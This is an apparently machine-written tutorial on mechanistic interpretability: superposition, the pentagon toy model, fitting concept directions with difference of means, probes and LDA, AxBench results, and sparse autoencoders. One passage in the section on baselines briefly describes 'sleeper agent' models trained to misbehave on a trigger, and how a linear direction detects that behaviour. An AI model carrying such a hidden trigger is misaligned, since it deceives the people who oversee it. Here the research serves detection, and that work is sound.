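# Finding interpretable directions in a transformer's residual stream and explaining what its neurons respond to

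## What directions, neurons and superposition are

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns, at each position, a probability to every token that could come next. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from these activations and from the weights, which are the numbers fixed in training that turn one list into the next. Much of the field's work is finding directions in the space of activations that stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a hostile tone, and describing what the network's individual units, called neurons, respond to. This work is harder because a neuron in a language model seems rarely to stand for just one thing. The most discussed explanation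 is superposition, the idea that a model may represent more properties of text than it has dimensions.

A list of d numbers is a vector, a point in a space of d dimensions. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If one of the vectors has length 1 (a unit vector, or direction), the dot product measures how far the other extends in that direction. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point opposite ways.

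### How a layer reads and writes

At each token position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned for that token, and every layer then adds to it. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and blocks exchange information only through it. To read, a block multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, which amounts to taking dot products with a set of learned directions. To write, it adds a vector of its own. After layer ℓ the stream is therefore a plain sum,

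h = embedding + (attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ) + (MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ).

Components add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so information stays there until a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions.

A neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP block. It has a vector of input weights w, a bias b and a vector of output weights u. Its activation is a = σ(w·h + b), where σ is a nonlinear function, and it adds a·u to the stream. The simplest σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With ReLU and a bias of −0.5, if w·h is 2, the activation is 1.5 and the neuron adds 1.5 times u to the stream. If w·h is 0.3, it adds nothing. The input weights therefore determine which pattern in the stream activates the neuron,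 and the output weights determine what it adds. Many current models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes the dot product of h with two input vectors, applies σ to one result and multiplies it by the other. The output side works the same way.

Most current models apply one more operation, layer normalisation, between the stream and each block. It takes a copy of the stream, subtracts the average of its coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that subtracting the average removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1), and that the division scales the rest to length √d. For example, the vector (3, 1, −1, 1) becomes (2, 0, −2, 0) and then (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), which has length 2, the square root of 4.

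The block thus receives the stream's direction but not its length, so a contribution of fixed size counts for less at a position where the rest of the stream adds up to a long vector. Apart from the one scaling factor per position, the operation is a fixed affine map (a matrix product plus a constant), which analysts usually fold into the next weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice and leaves normalisation out of its formulas. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean. This seems to make little difference. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that the vectors inside trained models are already nearly orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), which makes the subtraction redundant after training.

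### Where the coordinate axes mean something

A vector's coordinates depend on the axes used to measure it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis (a choice of axes) privileged when something in the architecture makes those axes different from all other directions. The MLP's hidden layer has a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's value separately. For example, if two neurons have values (1, −1), ReLU changes them to (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same input becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. But the original output, (1, 0), is (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated axes, so applying ReLU there gives a different result. This dependence on the axes encourages training to align features with single neurons but does not guarantee that it will.

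The residual stream has no such operation. Apply any rotation R to the stream, multiply every matrix that writes to it by R and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R, and the rotations cancel: the model's outputs are the same as before while every coordinate of the stream has changed. Coordinate 417 of the stream should therefore mean no more than any other direction, and someone who wants to interpret the stream has to find the meaningful directions by other means. (Layer normalisation, with its fixed direction (1, 1, …, 1) and its separate scale for each coordinate, is a small exception.)

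Trained models depart from this design. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found this in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values at some point in a test batch. If features lay in arbitrary directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, but they had far heavier tails. The heavy tails disappeared after a random rotation, which shows that the extreme values were aligned with the original axes. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike did not remove the extreme values. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed essentially as well, so the model did not need extreme values along the axes.

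The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate them back, plain stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam produces a different one. This shows how Adam could be the cause, but Elhage and colleagues don't conclude that it is. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds that most of the odd coordinates help predict frequent tokens. A few coordinates of the stream are therefore worth studying individually, but that is no reason to treat the other thousand or so as if they were neurons.

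### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model is held to represent: that the text is in French, say, or that the next word should be a number. The linear representation hypothesis makes two claims about features. They add up, so that an activation vector is a sum of contributions, one from each feature present. And each has a direction, so that its contribution always lies along the same vector and only its size varies. In symbols,

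h ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + …,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is its strength on the input at hand. The adding-up helps an interpreter only if the meaning of one feature does not depend on the values of the others, a property that Elhage and colleagues call decomposability. The hypothesis leaves open how a model works out that a text is in French, which may take many nonlinear steps; it concerns only the form in which the answer sits in the activations.

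There is good reason to expect features to lie along directions, because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product and can therefore detect such a feature in one step. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this hypothesis. The strong version holds that linear features are the best representation of every concept, and the weak version holds this only for some concepts. The evidence supports the weak version, and there are known exceptions to the strong one.

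The vector that carries a feature can differ from the vector that reads it, although people often speak of "the" direction of a feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the two in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose the feature "cat" contributes along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these vectors is 0.6, so reading "cat" with its own carrying vector would also pick up a good deal of "happy". The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it reads "cat" without picking up any "happy". Each feature's reading vector therefore has to be close to orthogonal to the carrying vectors of the *other* features. Where the dot product between them is not zero, there is interference, a false signal along one feature's direction that comes from another feature. Positive interference raises the reading and negative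 interference lowers it.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic when it activates for several apparently unrelated properties of the input. In superposition, a model uses directions that are not all orthogonal to represent more features than the space has dimensions.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer of two neurons, for example, two features could lie along the diagonals, at right angles to each other. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose despite there being enough neurons for every feature. Superposition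 can also occur without polysemantic neurons, since it can occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. How far superposition explains what researchers see in real language models is still an open question.

Superposition is possible because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A space of d dimensions can hold only d exactly orthogonal directions, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number it can hold grows exponentially with d. In 768 dimensions, the width of the small version of GPT-2, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in absolute value. These overlaps cause interference, so superposition is worthwhile only when its benefits outweigh that interference.

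### The toy model and its pentagon

Elhage and colleagues answered this in 2022 with a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is 0 with some probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x to Wx, a vector with fewer than n dimensions, and then tries to recover the features as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

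Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The matrix WᵀW contains all the dot products between these directions, with their squared lengths on the diagonal and the interference between features off it. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Its error has two terms. One falls as the network represents more features, and the other rises with the square of every overlap between their directions, which always cancels the gain. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are. In one experiment, the network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At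 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

The pentagon can be checked by hand. Place five unit vectors in the plane, 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and non-neighbours, 144 degrees apart, have cos 144° = −0.809. Set every bias to −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. Now let one feature be active at 1 and the others be 0:

| Feature | Dot product | After the bias | After the ReLU |
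|---|---|---|---|
| The active one | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Its two neighbours | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| The two others | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |

The network has distinguished five features in two dimensions. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and the bias cancels the positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's output to 0.691, which a trained network corrects by lengthening the vectors. In this example, a length of about 1.2, with the bias scaled to match, would bring the output back to 1. Even with longer vectors, a feature active at less than 0.309 would still produce an output of zero.

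The network can fail when two features are active at once. If two non-neighbours are both at 1, each receives 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is below zero, so the network outputs 0 for both. The feature between them receives 0.309 from each and the bias subtracts 0.309, so the network outputs 0.309 for it even though it is inactive. Two active neighbours are recovered correctly, because the 0.309 each adds to the other cancels the bias. When all five features are active, their vectors sum to zero and the network outputs 0 for every feature.

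Whether the pentagon is the better arrangement therefore depends on how sparse the features are. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and that all five matter equally. The alternative to the pentagon is to store two features exactly and use the bias to output the average value of the other three. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, and the expected squared error, summed over the features, is about 0.04 for the pentagon and 0.14 for the alternative. If each feature is active on half of inputs, the error is about 1.5 for the pentagon and 0.75 for the alternative.

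The two situations in the pentagon are called alternating and simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and another is absent, and the network has to avoid mistaking the overlap for the absent feature. In simultaneous interference, both features are present and the network has to recover both. The toy network uses its bias and ReLU to handle alternating interference, but it mostly fails at simultaneous interference. If two independent features each occur with probability p, the alternating case has a probability of about 2p and the simultaneous case p². At p = 0.01, these are 2% and 0.01%, so errors in the simultaneous case add little to the network's average loss.

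Real features are seldom independent. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, the toy network changed how it arranged its features. It placed features that occur together at right angles where it could, and gave opposite directions to features that never occur together. Both choices reduce interference between features that are active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that much of this geometry may be specific to the toy network.

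The number of features that fit depends on how many are active at once. Suppose k of n features are active. To keep the total interference on any reading small, each overlap must be smaller than roughly 1/k. The largest overlaps among n random directions shrink in proportion to √(log n / d), so the number of dimensions d has to grow like k² log n. Garg and colleagues prove that this is enough and that no arrangement with linear readings can do much better. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. If any nonlinear procedure can be used to read the features, about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough. A neuron, however, only adds a bias and an activation function to a linear reading, which does not significantly raise the number of features that fit.

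### Storing features and computing them

The pentagon is an example of storage. The features exist before the compression, and the network only has to carry them through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features and then recover them. The residual stream does the same kind of storage. GPT-2 small has to keep about 50,000 vocabulary tokens distinguishable in 768 dimensions. An MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. Researchers often call this kind of storage "bottleneck superposition".

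In the other kind, neuron superposition, an MLP layer computes more new features than it has neurons. This is harder to achieve because when a neuron's input is a sum of two features, the ReLU acts on the sum, so interference between the features affects the neuron's output.

For this case, Elhage and colleagues trained a second toy network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which could now be negative. The network had 100 features and 40 neurons. The standard solution, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When features were dense, each neuron was used for only one feature. When each feature was active on 10% of inputs, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all were highly polysemantic, yet the network still computed a useful approximation of the absolute values.

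Part of how it did this is visible in the weights. In one recurring arrangement, a neuron takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its activation to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. When B alone is at −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which gives the correct 1 at B's output and a stray ¼ at A's. When A alone is at 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct 1 at A's output and a stray 4 at B's. Nearly all the interference is therefore in this second case, and the network cancels it with another neuron that pushes B's output down strongly in exactly this case. The ReLU at the output then sets anything below zero to zero.

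At intermediate sparsity, many of these neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's highest activations come from its primary feature, while the secondary features produce weaker ones. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would find one clear meaning and miss the secondary features. Elhage and colleagues note the same pattern in real language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their highest activations but turn out to respond more weakly to other things.

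## Finding a direction for a concept from labelled examples

If a model represents a concept as a direction, the simplest way to find it is to compare the model's activations on texts with and without the concept. Researchers use the direction to detect the concept or to steer the model's output towards it, and a direction that is excellent for detection can be almost useless for steering. To detect the concept, they take the dot product of an activation with the direction and treat a high value as a sign that the concept is present. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text.

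### Contrasting texts and their activations

Finding a direction starts with a contrast set, which is two groups of texts that differ in the concept and as little as possible in anything else. The most tightly controlled sets use minimal pairs, such as "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was revolting". Any other average difference between the groups also ends up in the direction, so if one group's texts are longer or more formal, the direction will partly represent length or formality. The set can be small. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes 25 minimal-pair sentences per concept and builds a direction from them.

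The next choice is which token position to read the activations from. In a language model, the vector at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vectors at "bank" are therefore identical in every layer for "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was muddy", so no method can tell the two senses apart there. The last token is a common choice for a property of a whole text because its vector can depend on all of the text.

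The choice of layer also matters, because a word's representation changes from layer to layer. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) projected GPT-2 small's activations onto a positive–negative direction at successive layers for phrases such as "You never fail". The projection at "fail" was negative in the first couple of layers and positive a few layers later, once the representation included the effect of "never".

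Researchers usually compute candidate directions at several places in the model and keep the one that performs best. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who did this across different layers and several token positions after the user's instruction. The best of many candidates will look better than it is, so the final test needs texts that were not used to choose it.

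After collecting the activations, researchers usually subtract the mean activation over a broad corpus, because residual-stream vectors tend to share a large component unrelated to the concept. This centring matters when there is only one group of texts, because the group's mean is not very informative until a baseline is subtracted. With two groups, centring doesn't change the difference between their means, because the same vector is subtracted from both. In either case, it sets the reading for an average text to zero.

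Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, handle many concepts at once by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from each concept's mean. With two groups of texts, this gives half the ordinary difference in means, so the direction is the same. With more groups, it compares each concept with the average of them all, and they report that this improves steering.

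The last step is to test the fitted direction on texts with different sentence patterns and subjects, and on ordinary prose instead of templates. A direction fitted on one template will usually separate more texts from that template, so success there is little evidence that it captures the concept more generally.

### Three formulas

Write μ₊ for the mean activation of the texts with the concept and μ₋ for the mean of those without it. The simplest direction is the difference of means,

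v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Another option is to train a linear probe, a classifier that sees only the activations. Logistic regression, the usual kind, gives the probability that an activation h comes from a text with the concept as

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise the sum of −log p(h) over the positive examples and −log(1 − p(h)) over the negative ones, usually with a penalty on the length of w. The direction is w scaled to length 1.

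Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for the way activations vary within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each coordinate's variance around the group mean, and its other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from variation that is large but unrelated to the concept.

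An example in two dimensions shows what the correction does. Suppose that the concept moves the mean by (2, 0), that each coordinate has variance 1 within a group, and that the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Then Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (5.56, −4.44), which at length 1 is (0.78, −0.62). This is 39 degrees away from the difference of means. For normally distributed activations, the two directions compare as follows:

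| | Difference of means | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0.78, −0.62) |
| Distance between the group means along it | 2 | 1.56 |
| Standard deviation within a group along it | 1 | 0.47 |
| Separation in standard deviations | 2 | 3.3 |
| Errors with the threshold halfway | 16% | 5% |

The concept does not affect the second coordinate. But because the two coordinates rise and fall together, the second shows how much of the first is ordinary variation, and the corrected direction subtracts that part. As in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the best vector for reading a concept differs from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

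The subtraction makes the direction worse for steering, because later layers receive a vector unlike those the concept normally produces. Raising the first coordinate by 2 means adding 2.56 times the corrected direction, which also lowers the second coordinate by 1.6. Among real positive texts with the same first coordinate, the second has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average steered activation is 2.7 standard deviations from the mean for those texts.

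The same problem appears wherever people interpret the weights of a linear classifier. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues, which showed that such weights may reflect more than the signal of interest. Here, multiplying the corrected w by Σ remedies the problem by giving back μ₊ − μ₋.

The angle between the two directions depends on Σ. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that they coincide only when the difference of means is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying it by Σ only rescales it. Otherwise, the cosine between them is at least the smallest variance of the activations in any direction divided by the largest. In the example, this lower bound is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, while the actual cosine is 0.78.

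Logistic regression converges on the corrected direction when there is plenty of data and the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, but it approaches the difference of means when the regularization penalty is strong and the groups are equal in size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the logistic regression direction with the difference of means for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of the four cases. It fell to 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the groups overlapped more and turning away from the difference of means could improve classification more.

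*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) covers 36 datasets. Datasets that separated well along the difference of means also tended to separate well along the logistic-regression direction, but separation along the difference of means had no significant relationship with separation along the covariance-corrected direction.

For steering, the difference of means is the sensible first choice. It also needs the fewest examples, because it estimates only two averages. For detection, logistic regression is usually better when the groups overlap, and its offset b supplies a threshold. The corrected formula is also a good option for detection when there is a lot of data, which it needs because it has to estimate Σ. In 768 dimensions, Σ has about 295,000 distinct entries, and with fewer than about 768 examples it has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant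 to its diagonal, but if the constant is large, the resulting direction is close to the difference of means again.

### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues made an early attempt to take one concept, sentiment, through the whole procedure. Their training texts followed the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with either positive words in both blanks or negative words in both. They kept 30 of their 85 adjectives for testing. They fitted directions to the activations at the adjective and held back those at the verb to test on a different part of speech.

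The direction was fitted in five ways: difference of means, logistic regression, K-means clustering, principal component analysis and distributed alignment search. K-means ignored the labels, sorted the activations into two clusters and took the line between their centres. Principal component analysis took the direction of greatest variance. Distributed alignment search trained a direction so that replacing one text's value along it with another's would change the model's prediction.

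In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions found by difference of means and logistic regression had a cosine of 0.99. The lowest cosine between any two of the five methods' directions was 0.73, and none of the five had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpreted all five as noisy approximations of one sentiment direction. That is plausible, but all five methods used the same few dozen adjectives in the same sentence template, so any quirk of the template would have affected them all alike.

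Transfer to natural text is better evidence. They computed each direction's reading for tokens in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, took the top and bottom 0.1%, and had GPT-4 classify those tokens as positive, neutral or negative. The direction's sign matched the label for 78% of tokens with K-means, 80% with the difference of means, 81% with principal component analysis, 86% with alignment search and 89% with logistic regression. These are good results for such a small training set, but they cover only the extremes, and people checked GPT-4's labels only cursorily. Words in the wide middle of the range were neutral. Intervening on the directions also changed the model's outputs, though less on real film reviews than on the template.

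### AxBench

We can't tell from one well-behaved concept which method is best in general. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, in two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from descriptions of latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations.

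The training set for each concept had 144 texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive half by working the concept into its answers to instructions. The negative half, which was the same for every concept, consisted of the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions. The test set of about 72 texts also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

The measure of detection was AUROC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, each method intervened while Gemma answered 10 everyday instructions per concept, at 14 strengths. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Half the instructions served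 to choose the strength and the other half to measure the result. Averaged over the four layers, the main scores were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
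| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |

The probe and the difference of means detect equally well, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high for steering, as we would expect from the two-dimensional example. Its average steering score is still poor, at 0.239. An answer scores at least 1 unless one of its ratings is zero, so at least three quarters of the steered answers got a zero on at least one rating. ReFT-r1 did much better by training its direction partly on how well that direction made the model produce the positive texts.

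*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) had earlier found the same gap, using pairs of sentences that describe more and less pleasant situations. In Llama-2-7b-chat, logistic regression classified best, at about 83%, but in later layers it steered significantly worse than the other methods. Its direction also had a low cosine similarity with all of theirs, unlike in the sentiment study. The dataset had thousands of pairs and the distinction was harder to learn, and these are the conditions in which a classifier's direction differs most from the difference of means.

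Work from 2026 has raised steering scores, but prompting still does best. Xenos and colleagues, using their own judge and tuning, scored 0.48 for the difference of means on Gemma-2-9B, 0.84 for an improved version of it, and 1.03 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAE latents chosen and labelled by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts could steer about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. AxBench's low scores for SAEs were therefore partly due to labelling.

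For detection, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a score of 0.937 for a new kind of dictionary in layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model. The difference of means had already reached 0.946 in that layer.

A method can also steer well but detect poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses AxBench's concepts with a different protocol. In its steering test, a small trained adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA scored 0.914. As detectors, the adapter reached an AUROC of only 0.571 and LoRA 0.686.

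Even the difference of means can steer a model the wrong way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemma-2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly on held-out examples (AUROC 1.000). But adding the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. That direction was nearly orthogonal to one that does produce refusals (cosine −0.06).

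One likely reason is that the labels recorded whether the thing existed, while Galeone and colleagues wanted to change whether the model admitted not knowing. Without steering, the model made up an answer to about 70% of questions about invented things, so there was little reason to expect that pushing its activations towards "invented" would make it refuse. For steering, it is safer to contrast examples that show the desired behaviour with examples that don't.

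### Signs of a bad direction

The most common fault is a confounded label, where something other than the concept also differs between the groups. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a direction can separate them partly by writing style. A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, scored 0.914, close to the best methods. When a simple baseline does nearly as well as a direction, the test is weak evidence of what the model represents.

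To measure the effect of a confound, Xenos and colleagues took ten AxBench concepts and skewed the training texts so that about 90% came from one group of topics. The centred difference of means then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing what the confound is.

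Their own method does not require this. It finds a small set of directions along which activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts, and keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies in them. This lowered the cosine with the topic to 0.07 and raised the score to 0.543. It works because the other concepts' texts also vary in topic, so a confound that occurs only with the target concept would presumably remain.

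A probe may also learn the task itself from the labels, whatever the model represents. A linear classifier can fit any labelling of 100 activations in 768 dimensions, barring coincidences such as duplicate texts, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that the model represents the concept. Testing the probe on held-out texts can expose this problem. But if those texts repeat words from the training texts, the probe can still succeed by memorising which word goes with which label.

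Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. A control task gives each word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. As Barez and colleagues set out, the probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on sentiment and 55% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scores 97% and 90%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 40 points and the other only 7, so the linear probe's result is much better evidence about the activations, despite its lower accuracy. High selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing that requires an experiment such as steering or ablation (removing the direction).

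Random directions are another useful baseline. On the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant situations, they classified about 60% correctly in later layers, so a fitted direction there should be judged against 60% rather than 50%. Barez and colleagues describe a more extreme case from 2024, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. A difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of activation were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Such a direction can still be used to detect the behaviour, but its accuracy is little evidence of what it represents.

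In a small sample, noise in the residual stream's few very large coordinates can dominate the difference of means. Suppose the concept shifts the activations by a vector of length 5 in 768 dimensions, and each group has 50 unpaired texts. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the difference of means is 20 along the large coordinate and about 5.5 along all the others combined. The estimated direction would then be roughly 76 degrees from the true one, compared with about 48 degrees without the large coordinate. A direction with most of its length in one or two coordinates may therefore reflect noise rather than the concept.

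*Evaluating hidden directions* divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which stops large coordinates from dominating a detector. This doesn't help with steering, because converting the difference of means back to the original scale restores the original error. More texts reduce this error, and so do minimal pairs, because much of the unrelated variation cancels within each pair.

Finally, the activations may come from the wrong tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that models store a summary of a clause's sentiment at the comma or full stop after it, and use this summary when processing later tokens. Activations taken only from the emotional words would therefore miss part of what the model stores. Averaging over every token, as AxBench does for the difference of means, dilutes a concept that affects only a few tokens. If a concept shifts one token in ten by 5 units and a difference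 in style shifts every token by 1, the average contains 0.5 units of the concept and 1 of style.

Scoring a new text with the direction involves the same choice. The maximum over tokens suits a concept that appears in a single word, and the average suits one that runs through the whole text. Wu and colleagues describe their scoring as a maximum in one place and an average in another, so comparing a new result with theirs requires checking which one the code uses.

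## Finding directions without labels by sparse dictionary learning

With labelled examples, researchers can find directions only for concepts that someone has already thought of. To find other concepts a model represents, they run an unsupervised method on activations from ordinary text, then check what the resulting directions respond to. The most widely used method is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Principal component analysis (PCA) is older and simpler, and its limits explain the sparse autoencoder's design.

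### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the unit vector v along which the centred activations h vary most, which is the v that maximises the average of (v·h)². Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first r components give the smallest squared reconstruction error of any r-dimensional subspace, so PCA is good for compression. It can also find a concept that dominates the variance, as sentiment did in the film-review template of Tigges and colleagues.

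But because its directions are orthogonal, PCA returns at most d of them, however many features the model stores. Even those d need not be features. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose that exactly one feature is active at a time, always at strength 1, and that all three are equally common. The activations then have a variance of 0.5 in every direction, so every pair of perpendicular axes is an equally good PCA solution, and no pair includes more than one of the feature directions. But a plot of the activations would show just three points, one for each feature. PCA misses the feature directions because it doesn't use the fact that few features are active at once.

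### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does use that fact. Its encoder turns an activation h into m numbers, one for each latent, where m is usually many times d:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

Its decoder turns them back into an approximation of h:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each latent has a row of W_enc, which reads the activation, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two can differ for the same reason that the best vector for reading "cat" differed from the vector that carried it. A latent's "direction" usually means its decoder column.

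Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m),

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. A more natural penalty would be the number of active latents, known as L0. But a small change in a latent's value almost never changes that number, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives training nothing to follow. The decoder columns also need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise, training could halve every z and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

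The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. If a latent has exactly the right direction for a feature of strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, and its minimum is at z = a − λ/2. Every strength therefore comes out too low by λ/2, and features weaker than that disappear. Most later variants avoid this by changing the rule that decides which latents are active:

| Variant | Rule for sparsity or order | Main setting |
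|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalise the sum of the latents' values | λ |
| Gated | Use one set of weights to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength | λ |
| JumpReLU | Keep a latent's value only above a threshold learned for that latent | λ |
| TopK | Keep the k largest values at each token | k |
| BatchTopK | Keep the B × k largest values across a batch of B tokens | k |
| Matryoshka | Make the first few latents rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group, and so on | Group sizes |

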